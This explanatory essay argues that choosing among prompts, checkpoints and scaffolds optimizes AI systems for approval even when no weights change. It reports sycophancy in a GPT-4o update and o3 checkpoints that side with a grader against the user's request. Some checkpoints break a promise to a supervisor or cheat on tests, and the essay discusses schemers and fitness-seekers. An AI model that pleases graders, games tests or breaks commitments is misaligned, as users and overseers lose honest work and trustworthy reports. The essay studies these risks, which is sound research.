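# Choosing among prompts, checkpoints and scaffolds as a form of optimization

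## Systems that propose many candidates and keep the most approved

Optimization by selection means producing several candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Developers who build products on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do this with almost every part of the product they can change. They try several prompts, model checkpoints and scaffolds (the software around the model), and keep whichever ones people, or some stand-in for people, seem to like best. Even if the model never learns from the scores, the product drifts toward whatever scores well, because versions that score badly don't reach users.

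A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how input text becomes output text. Training sets the weights, and developers usually freeze them afterward, but much of the system around them can still change.

The prompt consists of the instructions, worked examples and job description that go into the model along with the user's own words. A developer can change it by editing a text file. A checkpoint is one of the many sets of weights saved during a training run. Replacing the checkpoint in service with another changes the weights in use, but the developer is only choosing between existing files, not computing a new update from the result of the comparison. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, steps and retries, and a programmer can rewrite it without changing the weights.

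These swaps can be very fast. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, over a weekend in April 2025, the company found that an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter and validate users too readily. Without retraining the model, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

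Developers can vary more than prompts, checkpoints and scaffolds. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) also lists tool access, retrieval, permissions and the routing of requests between models. He warns against making such changes sound more innocent than they are. If a new instruction gives a system access to files, including one with the test answers, "a short edit to the prompt" doesn't adequately describe the change.

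### A contract-review assistant and its sixteen prompts

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads supplier contracts and writes a short report on the risky clauses. The model comes from an outside vendor, so the company cannot change its weights. The team writes 16 prompts. One tells the model to list every departure from the company's standard terms, another to describe the few most serious risks in plain language, and another to quote each clause before commenting on it. The team runs all 16 on the same batch of old contracts. Legal department reviewers approve or reject each report, and the team keeps the prompt with the most approvals.

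The *proposer* is the model or configured system that produces a candidate answer or plan, in this case the vendor's model running under one of the prompts. The *selector* is the person, metric or program that determines which candidate is kept, in this case the reviewers' marks together with the team's rule of keeping the prompt with the highest share of approved reports. That share is an *approval metric*, meaning any score that stands for someone's approval. The winning prompt becomes a *configuration*, which is a prompt, checkpoint or scaffold that stays in use after the choice and shapes all later outputs.

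The last of these matters because the choice of prompt affects every contract the company later feeds in. The team could instead have kept one prompt, generated 16 reports on each new contract and sent on the best. That is also selection, but each choice would affect only one report. Wahi makes the same distinction between a misleading explanation given while refining an answer in one conversation, which may spoil that answer, and a misleading instruction accepted into a shared prompt, which can spoil a whole class of answers.

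The example is invented, but the procedure is common. *General Social Agents* (2025), a paper on using language models to predict how people behave, describes a "selection method" that starts with a finite library of candidate prompts and picks or mixes those that best fit the training data. The paper then compares the result with the unprompted model on data from a separate setting, to see whether the improvement carries over. Commercial tools also write new prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* rewrites a prompt using Good/Bad marks, written critiques and the results of automatic graders, and it can start with as few as three rows of data.

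### What counts as approval

The reviewers in the example give human ratings, the most direct approval metric and usually the most expensive. OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* recommends that developers who don't know the subject have an expert do the marking, as the contract team has done. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons gather ratings at almost no cost, but only from users who choose to click. In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to two groups of users and compares how the groups react. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release, looking at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

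Where people are too slow or too expensive, a judge model can replace them. This is a language model that scores an output against a set of criteria. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents* combines human review, judge models and repeated prompt refinement, and progresses from quick manual revision to a fully automated loop. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, also depend on human judgment. A right answer in mathematics needs nobody's approval, but somebody chose the tasks and wrote the answer key, and developers generally treat the score as a sign of something broader than performance on those tasks. OpenAI describes its test sets as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users.

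Each of these scores can inform more than one kind of decision. An OpenAI guide to prompt improvement notes that a team with automatic graders can use them to evaluate any change to the system, whether to the prompt or to the model's parameters. The same data can also be used directly in training. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such ratings also figured in the A/B tests that helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. A model reported as "not trained on user approval" may therefore still have been selected using it.

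### Changing the weights and changing what is kept

Training on a score works by small corrections. OpenAI describes the loop in outline: present the model with a prompt, have it generate responses, rate them, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In its simplest mathematical form, with weights θ, an input x, a response y and a rating r, one such update is

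θ_new = θ + η · r · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x, ∇ is the gradient (the direction in which to nudge each weight so as to make that response more likely) and η is the size of the step. A high rating pushes the weights further in that direction. A negative one pushes them back. Repeat this many thousands of times and the model itself is different.

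Selection has no such step. If A(p) is the approval rate of prompt p, the contract team computes

p_kept = the prompt with the largest A(p) among p₁, …, p₁₆,

and θ appears nowhere on the left-hand side. The score affects which prompt survives, and nothing else. Some prompt-search methods borrow the vocabulary of training and call a written critique of a prompt a "textual gradient", a usage that *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes in its title.

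Updates to the weights, as Wahi explains, can turn behaviour that was vanishingly rare in the original model into something it does routinely, whereas selection can only keep what some candidate already does. This restricts selection less when the candidates are prompts, because a single line of instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Filtering candidates with an imperfect test can also have a different effect from training against that test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives an example. Developers have a list of training ideas, of which only 10% yield an aligned model, one that behaves as they intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.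 Developers who discard every failure and try again until a model passes therefore end up with an aligned model half the time. If they instead build the test into training as a penalty, the author's intuition is that the figure stays near 10%, because training will nudge a bad model just far enough to pass the test.

In practice, as the essay acknowledges, developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they push the score as high as they can instead of stopping at a pass. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean division between training signals and validation signals, arguing that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment.

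Still, the example supports a real distinction, which is good news for anyone who wants to use a test as a filter. But discarding alone raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, with no gradient steps taken on the test. The same arithmetic applies to any trait the test favours. If one prompt in ten produces flattering reports, and reviewers pass 90% of those prompts but only 10% of the rest, then half of the prompts that pass produce flattering reports.

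### Why designers separate proposing from judging

There are good reasons to build systems in which one component proposes and another chooses. The engineer Eric Drexler makes a general case for them in his essay *The Open Agency Model*. He contrasts them with the unitary agent that dominated earlier discussion of AI risk, which holds its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, possibly in secret or against opposition.

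An open agency separates these jobs. People supply goals as prompts to several different generative models, which return a range of plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose among them, and most are discarded. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with schedules and budgets, while monitors report back so that the plan can change. Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where the system suggests itineraries, advises on them, and makes the bookings.

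Drexler argues that this has several advantages. A plan has to exist as a document that other components can interpret, as can people with some caveats, so it is harder for the plan to stay hidden inside a model. A planner that takes its goal from a prompt has no goal of its own to defend when someone changes the prompt. And because different parts check one another, a flaw in any one of them does less damage. Drexler adds that his model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so very powerful AI models could in principle fill every role.

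Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute already described AI as a set of services, guided by concrete human goals and "informed by strong models of human (dis)approval". In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing generative models propose plans, and humans, advised by AI, choose among them.

This can easily lead to the reassuring inference that the proposer's plans are not shaped to win the selector's approval. The reasoning is that training builds dispositions from what it rewards, and the proposer was never rewarded for winning that approval. Its weights stay the same whether the selector keeps its plan or discards it.

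Drexler supplies much of the material for this argument, but he doesn't take it as far. In his essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he argues that current development methods do not by default give AI systems a drive to survive, because their own persistence is not part of the training objective. But he also says that selection is real and tips toward being "useful and pleasing to humans". He compares AI systems to domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, without ever having aimed to.

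The cattle example shows where the inference goes wrong. Whether a frozen proposer has an incentive to please may well depend on how it was trained before it was frozen. But even without such an incentive, the contract team's reports can come to suit the reviewers' tastes, because the team rejected 15 of the 16 prompts. Wahi makes the general point that the absence of weight updates does not imply that the system as a whole isn't adapting. In Drexler's picture, the selector rejects plans and leaves the planner unchanged, whereas a team that rejects a prompt changes what will do the planning from then on.

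### In what sense the pressure is hidden

The optimization pressure is hidden in ordinary ways that don't require anyone to conceal anything. A prompt is arguably the most open part of the system, because people can read it, compare it with earlier versions and roll it back, which is harder to do meaningfully with a few hundred billion weights.

Selection among prompts, checkpoints and scaffolds is spread over many engineering decisions. In a large company, one group may choose the checkpoint, another the prompt, and a third how often the scaffold retries a failed step, each with its own test and a sensible reason. OpenAI says its ChatGPT updates often combine many small changes that staff have tested independently. Its early assessment of the April 2025 update was that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may together have tipped the model toward sycophancy. Some of those changes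 were to training, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it does show how a model's behavior can shift without any single decision being responsible.

The pressure is also missing from the training log. A training log records details of a run, such as the rating at each step and how far the model has moved from its starting point. The contract team never ran any training, so it has no log, and the vendor's log ended before the team wrote its first prompt. An auditor who searched the vendor's records for a reward tied to these reviewers' approval would correctly report finding none, but would learn nothing about the 16 prompts.

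Finally, people seldom record how much selection they have done. Suppose the contract team, having chosen its prompt from 16, then compares 4 checkpoints and 3 scaffolds. That makes 23 candidates if it settles one question at a time, and 192 if it tries every combination. The product's documentation will probably name only the winner. The possible size of the selection effect depends on the number of candidates, so a team that has lost count cannot estimate it afterwards. Wahi recommends that anyone optimizing prompts record at least the total length of the prompt, the examples added to it, the cumulative change and any reuse of test material, since many small edits can add up to a large one. That list does not include the prompts that a team tried and dropped.

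## Selection pressure and the incentive to be chosen

Taken one premise at a time, the reassuring inference about frozen proposers has four steps:

1. Training never rewarded the proposer for winning this selector's approval.
2. So the proposer has no *learned incentive*, meaning a disposition to seek selection that training has put into the proposer itself.
3. So the proposer does not pursue approval.
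4. So nothing in the system optimizes for approval.

The last step fails even if everything before it is true. Suppose the contract team replaces its prompt writers with a program that strings together random instructions from a list of phrases. The program contains no information about the reviewers. If the team still tests the prompts and keeps the one with the most approvals, that prompt will tend to suit the reviewers better than one picked at random, unless all the prompts are equally good. The optimization happens in the team's selection rule, which works whether the prompts come from an eager proposer, an indifferent one or a random process.

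*Selection pressure* is the shift in a system's behaviour that comes from keeping high-scoring candidates and dropping the rest. It requires candidates that differ in ways that affect the score and somebody who acts on the score, but the proposer doesn't need a motive. The argument could therefore show at most that the proposer adds no pressure of its own. That would still be worth knowing, because a proposer that is trying to win may find weaknesses in the reviewers that random variation would miss. However, the earlier steps of the argument are weaker than they look.

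### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes several senses of "incentive". An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak, has too little data or is unlucky.

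These definitions refer only to scores and behaviour, so applying them doesn't require a view on whether machines want things. Krueger and colleagues wrote them for learning algorithms, but they also fit the contract team reasonably well. If the reviewers tend to approve reports that sound confident, an incentive to sound confident exists as soon as they start marking. It stays hidden from the vendor's model, whose weights never change, but is revealed to the larger process made up of the model, the 16 prompts and the team's rule. That process will settle on a confident-sounding prompt if the 16 include one. The comforting argument is only about the model, so it leaves out the part of the system that responds to the incentive.

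Krueger and colleagues were worried about *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by predicting better. It can also do so by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones, which most people would regard as cheating. Designers often hide this second route from the learner, for instance by making the learner *myopic*, so that only the immediate result of each action affects its training. Krueger and colleagues tested whether the route stays hidden once designers add an *outer loop*, a slower process that selects among the results of faster training or generation runs.

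### How population-based training works

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed at DeepMind as a way to tune hyperparameters. Those are the settings, such as the size of each training step, that govern how a model learns. The procedure runs as follows:

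1. Start a population of models, each with its own weights θ and hyperparameters h.
2. Train each one for a while with ordinary gradient steps, θ ← step(θ | h).
3. Measure each model's performance, p = eval(θ).
4. *Exploit*: where a model lags behind, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with copies of a better model's.
5. *Explore*: randomly alter the copied hyperparameters, or draw new ones, and go back to training.
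6. At the end, return the weights with the highest p.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that eval, the function that determines which models get copied, can differ from the function that the gradient steps improve, though the two should be correlated. Eval needn't even be differentiable. In their translation experiments, they selected models by BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations.

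"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" gives a toy problem in which a population can improve a score without using its gradient. The true score is Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both weights are zero, and both start at 0.9. The program can measure Q but can train only on a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where the hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ set how much each weight counts. One worker has h = (1, 0), so its training shrinks θ₀ and ignores θ₁. The other has h = (0, 1), so its training shrinks θ₁ and ignores θ₀. Working alone, each gets stuck at Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. With copying, a worker can inherit weights in which θ₀ is already small, receive new hyperparameters that put some weight on θ₁, and continue raising Q from there.

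The claim that "the model was never trained on that score" can be true of every gradient step in a run, even if the score considerably influenced the final weights because developers used it to choose among checkpoints.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues used a version that copies the best 20% of learners over the worst 20% every T training steps. They built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

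In the prediction task, a learner guesses two numbers each round, both drawn from bell curves centred on zero, and is scored on its squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the current round's expected error. But if the guess for one of the numbers exceeds 0.5, the other number's variance drops to zero in the next round, making it perfectly predictable. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next round's. A myopic learner should still guess zero, because the benefit always arrives one round too late to influence the update.

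The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did in the round before:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by half a point this round, whatever happened last round, and lowers it by a full point next round. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to optimize only its present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails, because the test checks whether a learner that is supposed to ignore the future does so.

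The myopic learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed under population-based training with a large population. The scoring rule was the same, and the inner training was still myopic. Shorter intervals made failure more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to copy. Larger populations did too, because they were more likely to contain an outlier that sacrificed present reward, which the outer loop then copied.

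The agents cooperated even at T = 1, when selection happens every round and the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. A longer outer horizon can favor cooperation, since an agent selected every ten rounds has a better tenth round if it cooperated through the first nine, but this doesn't explain the cooperation at T = 1.

Krueger and colleagues think a correlation is responsible, and work through an example with five agents and no inner training. All five are cooperating and earning 0 until one defects and earns 1/2, so the program replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the new defector earns 1/2 because its own last move was to cooperate, while the original defector earns −1/2, so the program copies the new defector over the old one. By the same table, both defectors earn −1/2 in the round after that and the three cooperators earn 0, so the program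 replaces a defector with a cooperator. An agent gains from defecting only in the first round it defects. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and selection rewards it for that earlier move.

Two control experiments support this. An outer loop that adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over the last T rounds produced cooperation only when T was above 1, as expected under the long-horizon explanation. With no outer loop, a myopic form of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running average of the reward for each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, the agent started from a cooperative state with one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

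The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment in a fixed rotation. If a learner gives something up to improve the next round, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, which raises a competitor's score. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was the smallest population (10 learners) with selection every round, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

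### A news recommender that changes its readers

The third experiment was closer to a real product, though Krueger and colleagues call it an extremely crude model of one. The simulated service has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article on a subject always increases that type of user's interest in it. Users become more likely to return if they like what they see and less likely if they don't. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

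The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matched random seeds and 20 agents per trial. They left out the hyperparameter changes, so the outer loop only copied the weights of the more accurate recommenders over those of the less accurate ones, once every ten steps.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also changed the readership faster, and the readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed into a single type of user. The extra shift remained when the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, so higher accuracy alone didn't explain it, but it appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, the populations under selection caused less shift than the others, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the opportunity.

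The experiment shows that copying the winners can increase a shift in readers, but not that real recommenders change their readers, because the environment guarantees some shift by construction. Here, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift when used with population-based training, and without that training it mainly hampered learning. The researchers' explanation is that the copies of the service become less alike as their audiences change, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next.

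The same remedy may not work on a product. A company could reassign users between two versions of an assistant every day, so that neither version benefits from having made its own users easier to please. But real groups of users differ from one another and change over time, and the rotation failed under that condition.

### How much of this carries over to prompts

Population-based training is a much stronger outer loop than a team choosing a prompt. It copies weights, so it can directly preserve whatever internal settings produced the unintended behaviour, and it does so many times in a single run. Krueger and colleagues cite both features as reasons it has more control over what learners become than most outer-loop methods. A contract team that picks one prompt out of 16 and stops copies no weights and selects only once. The closest counterpart in ordinary development is probably a company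 that picks the best-liked of several model versions, trains new versions from it, and picks again.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. It treats outer loops as a real source of selection pressure, but one generally much weaker than gradient descent, and so sets them aside when estimating how likely schemers are. In one of its examples, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft while ordinary training updates them, and somebody then keeps whichever did best in the final game. This favours agents that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one. Another example is "grad student descent", in which researchers try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work.

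That seems right for the original question of whether training would produce a system with long-term plans of its own. It settles much less about whether a product will become more flattering, since that can happen without any new goal. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 tests with language models, so the size of the effect there is a guess. The models in the experiments were tiny (the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number) and started with no significant dispositions, whereas a language model already has many before selection begins.

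### What selection favours, and why motives still matter

The behavioural selection model, a framework from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attempts to predict which of those dispositions will last. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, roughly any internal processing that influences what a system does. The model traces the consequences of each pattern's actions during training and testing, including whether they lead to the pattern having influence through deployment. We should expect the finished system to contain the patterns whose actions have this effect.

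On this view, selection for deployment shapes an AI system, along with gradient updates. If a pattern of behavior leads testers to reject a checkpoint, it has no further influence, however much reward it earned in training. A pattern that appeals to testers continues to have influence, even if no update reinforced it for that appeal.

Several very different kinds of pattern can do well under the same selection pressure. A *fitness-seeker* aims at selection or something close to it, such as reward. A *schemer* aims at selection because being deployed will help it achieve some other, longer-term goal. A *kludge* is a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, such as saying agreeable things to users or writing code that returns the expected test answers. If one behavior scores best, all three will produce it during training, so observing them there can't tell them apart.

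A kludge and a fitness-seeker behave differently when the selection criteria change. Suppose the contract company replaces its reviewers with stricter ones who dislike confident summaries. A kludge that learned to sound confident will keep doing so, while a fitness-seeker that can tell what the new reviewers like will change its style to suit them. So the comforting argument is partly right about the kludge, which isn't seeking anyone's approval, but the company still gets reports that its old reviewers liked for the wrong reasons.

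Critics have objected that the framework omits reflection, since a system that can think about its own aims might revise them in ways that no selection process favoured. Defenders accept this, and allow that reflection could even be the main source of AI motivations. They also concede that the framework omits many of the concrete ways a motive can form. Human motives, for example, owe much to culture as well as to natural selection, and AI systems with better memory and more contact with one another may change in a similar way after release. The framework is therefore useful for predicting what a given selection process favours, but much less reliable for predicting what a system will end up caring about.

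### Whether language models come without the incentive

The comforting argument's first premise, that the vendor's model was never trained on these particular reviewers, is usually true. But the model was almost certainly trained on the verdicts of other judges. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, and coding and reasoning models on scores from automatic graders. A disposition to look for and please whoever is judging would carry over to a new judge without further training.

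Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for something close to this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. As with the fitness-seeker and the kludge, a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders favour, never how an AI system responds. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how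 much their style differed.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers put this down to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more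 suggestible in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks, but results were mixed on others.

The researchers also tried a choice with moral content, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This table gives the share of runs in which the model broke it:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
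|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern. The late checkpoint broke the promise at about the same rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more striking, because the late checkpoint, when told that the grader cared about honesty, became far more honest than the early one did under the same documents.

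These were intermediate checkpoints that no customer ever used, and the o3 result comes from a single run. But when gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run, was tested with the same method, its behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on tests during training. A developer who freezes a released model may well be starting with a proposer that already responds to its judge's apparent preferences.

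That matters only if the proposer has some idea of who is judging and by what standard. It can often get one from its context, the text and files it has been given. A scaffold may pass back the score of an earlier attempt, or a prompt may include a note that a panel will compare several answers. Højmark and colleagues give some examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, from the o3 checkpoints. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. In another, a model added irrelevant code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

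However, models may not work harder for outcomes they prefer. Language models choose consistently when repeatedly asked which of two outcomes they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their favourite outcomes in return for high-quality work. In every task and every model they tested, the work was no better than when they offered outcomes the models disliked, or nothing. If that holds generally, telling models in the prompt that the best plan wins may do very little.

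The two results can both be true. Earning a prize takes better work, but a model may be able to suit a grader's known taste with no extra ability or effort, for example by writing double quotation marks instead of single ones. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement in a prompt or recognise it as a test. Some models in their trials did so, and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward them for it.

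### Whether a few choices can matter

Someone who accepts all this might still doubt that choosing among prompts or checkpoints makes the problem worse. Gradient descent adjusts every weight over an enormous number of examples. A team that picks one prompt out of 16 supplies at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to construct a new motive. The same doubt can be put in terms of *slack*, which *Scheming AIs* uses to mean how much suboptimal behaviour a training process tolerates. A process that intervenes only a handful of times, based only on a total score, leaves a lot of slack.

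This is hard to dispute as a claim about building motives, but four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one candidate out of 16, and the selector doesn't have to build a motive that one of them already has. Suppose, for example, that a team compares the early and late o3 checkpoints on coding tasks and keeps the better coder. That is likely to be the late one, since the run was meant to improve performance. The team then also gets a model whose honesty varies by 78 percentage points depending on what it has learned about its grader, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint. Reinforcement learning produced that sensitivity, but users get it because of the team's choice.

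Something similar can happen with prompts, even though every candidate uses the same weights. Suppose one of the contract team's 16 prompts mentions that the legal department will score each report. If the vendor's model is disposed to please a judge, that sentence may activate the disposition and make the reports more agreeable to lawyers. The team will then keep the prompt if it gets the most approvals. Without that disposition, the sentence makes little difference, and the prompt wins or loses on its other merits.

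How much a team should worry therefore depends heavily on what the candidates already contain, which the team can partly check before it starts choosing. It can run the same model with and without any mention of a judge, or change the judge's stated tastes, and see whether the model's reports change in response. A model that doesn't react may have recognised the test, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

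## How far a choice among n candidates can move a system

*Best-of-n* selection means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. A trait can appear in the winner only if at least one of the n candidates has it, which limits how far a single choice can move the system, however the candidates are scored.

If each candidate independently has a trait with probability p, the chance that at least one of n has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. One choice therefore multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most n. Suppose 0.1% of the prompts the contract team might write would make the model invent clause numbers. Even if the reviewers always chose a prompt with this flaw when there was one, the prompt chosen from 16 would have it at most 1.6% of the time.

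This limit is reassuring about rare traits, but much less so about common ones. No similar limit applies to how far a choice can reduce a trait. If the reviewers always prefer candidates without the trait, the chosen candidate has it only when all 16 do, which happens with probability p¹⁶.

| Share of possible prompts with the trait | Highest chance that the winner of 16 has it | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
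| 0.1% | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 14.9% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 81.5% | practically 0 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.0015% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 18.5% |

If half of the possible prompts produce reports that admit uncertainty, and reviewers always mark such reports down, then the winner among 16 randomly drawn prompts will produce such reports only about once in 65,536 attempts. A single choice can therefore remove a common good habit far more easily than it can introduce a rare bad one.

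Many teams keep trying candidates until one is good enough, rather than comparing a fixed number. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure too. If a share w of candidates passes, each passing candidate becomes 1/w times as likely as before, so 1/w takes the place of n. In the earlier example of a test for misaligned models, 18% of the models passed, so no trait could become more than about 5.6 times as common. Alignment became 5 times as common, which is close to that limit.

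### The distance in nats and bits

A limit on each trait doesn't tell us how far the system has moved overall. The usual measure for this is *KL divergence*, which describes how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P gives the probability of each output before selection and Q the probability after it, then

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q(y)/P(y)) over outputs y drawn from Q.

The divergence is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A divergence of zero means selection has changed nothing.

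To calculate it for best-of-n, we need the probability that each output wins. Beirami and colleagues rank all possible outputs by score, assuming no ties. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then:

1. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ.
2. All n draws score strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ.
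3. Output y wins when the first of these happens without the second, so its probability of winning is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Now suppose that every individual output is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts. We can then describe an output by its percentile v, a number between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the winner's percentile has density n·vⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest near the top. Substituting this into the definition gives

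KL = log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log v for the winner) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log v under that density is −1/n. For 16 candidates, this comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be far too high when a few outputs are very likely. If a model can answer only "heads" or "tails", each with probability one half, then choosing the best of 16 answers, or of any larger number, moves it by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula was also much too high, even at about 20 candidates, when they asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, for the capital of France, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Likewise, a contract team whose 16 prompts are slight rewordings of one another has applied less selection than the number 16 suggests.

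Their proof assumes a finite number of possible outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, removes that assumption with a different proof based on the *data-processing inequality*. This is the rule that putting two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them.

Mroueh also shows that selection can raise a score's average by at most √(2σ² × KL), where σ is the score's standard deviation before selection and KL is in nats. This holds if extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve. The limit is 1.92 standard deviations for 16 candidates and 3.02 for 256, so using sixteen times as many candidates raises it by a little over one standard deviation. The same inequality applies to any other number measured on an output, such as the length of a report.

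### The four bits in the choice

The four yes-or-no answers that pick out one of 16 prompts carry at most 4 bits, or 2.77 nats. The figure of 1.84 nats, about 2.65 bits, is lower because it measures a different quantity.

Once the 16 prompts have been written, a random pick gives each a probability of 1/16, and the team's decision gives the winner a probability of 1. The divergence between these two distributions is exactly 4 bits. If we instead consider what kind of prompt the company will end up using, before any have been written, the divergence is at most 2.65 bits. The other 1.35 bits are the information that the 15 other prompts scored lower, which has no effect on the reports.

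### One choice per report or one choice for good

Whether the candidates are reports or prompts matters a great deal once the system has been running for a while, though it hasn't mattered to the discussion so far.

If the company processes 1,000 contracts, generates 16 reports on each and sends out the best, each report can move by up to 1.84 nats and the whole set by up to about 1,840. If it instead picks one of 16 prompts at the start and generates one report per contract, the entire deployment history can move by at most log 16, or 2.77 nats, however many contracts arrive. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Once a prompt is in place, the same model turns the same contracts into reports whether reviewers picked the prompt or drew it at random, so the histories can't differ by more than the choices of prompt do.

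Picking a prompt concentrates the effect of selection in a single choice, so it isn't necessarily milder than picking each report. Suppose that under a fixed prompt, 0.1% of reports misquote a clause, and the reviewers happen to prefer those reports. Choosing the best of 16 drafts for each report then produces up to about 16 misquoting reports in 1,000, scattered among the good ones. Now suppose instead that one possible prompt in 1,000 makes the model misquote clauses in every report. The best of 16 prompts has at most a 1.6% chance of being such a prompt, but if it is, all 1,000 reports are wrong. The average number of bad reports is the same in both cases, but the company will probably notice the recurring errors in the first case and will usually see none in the second.

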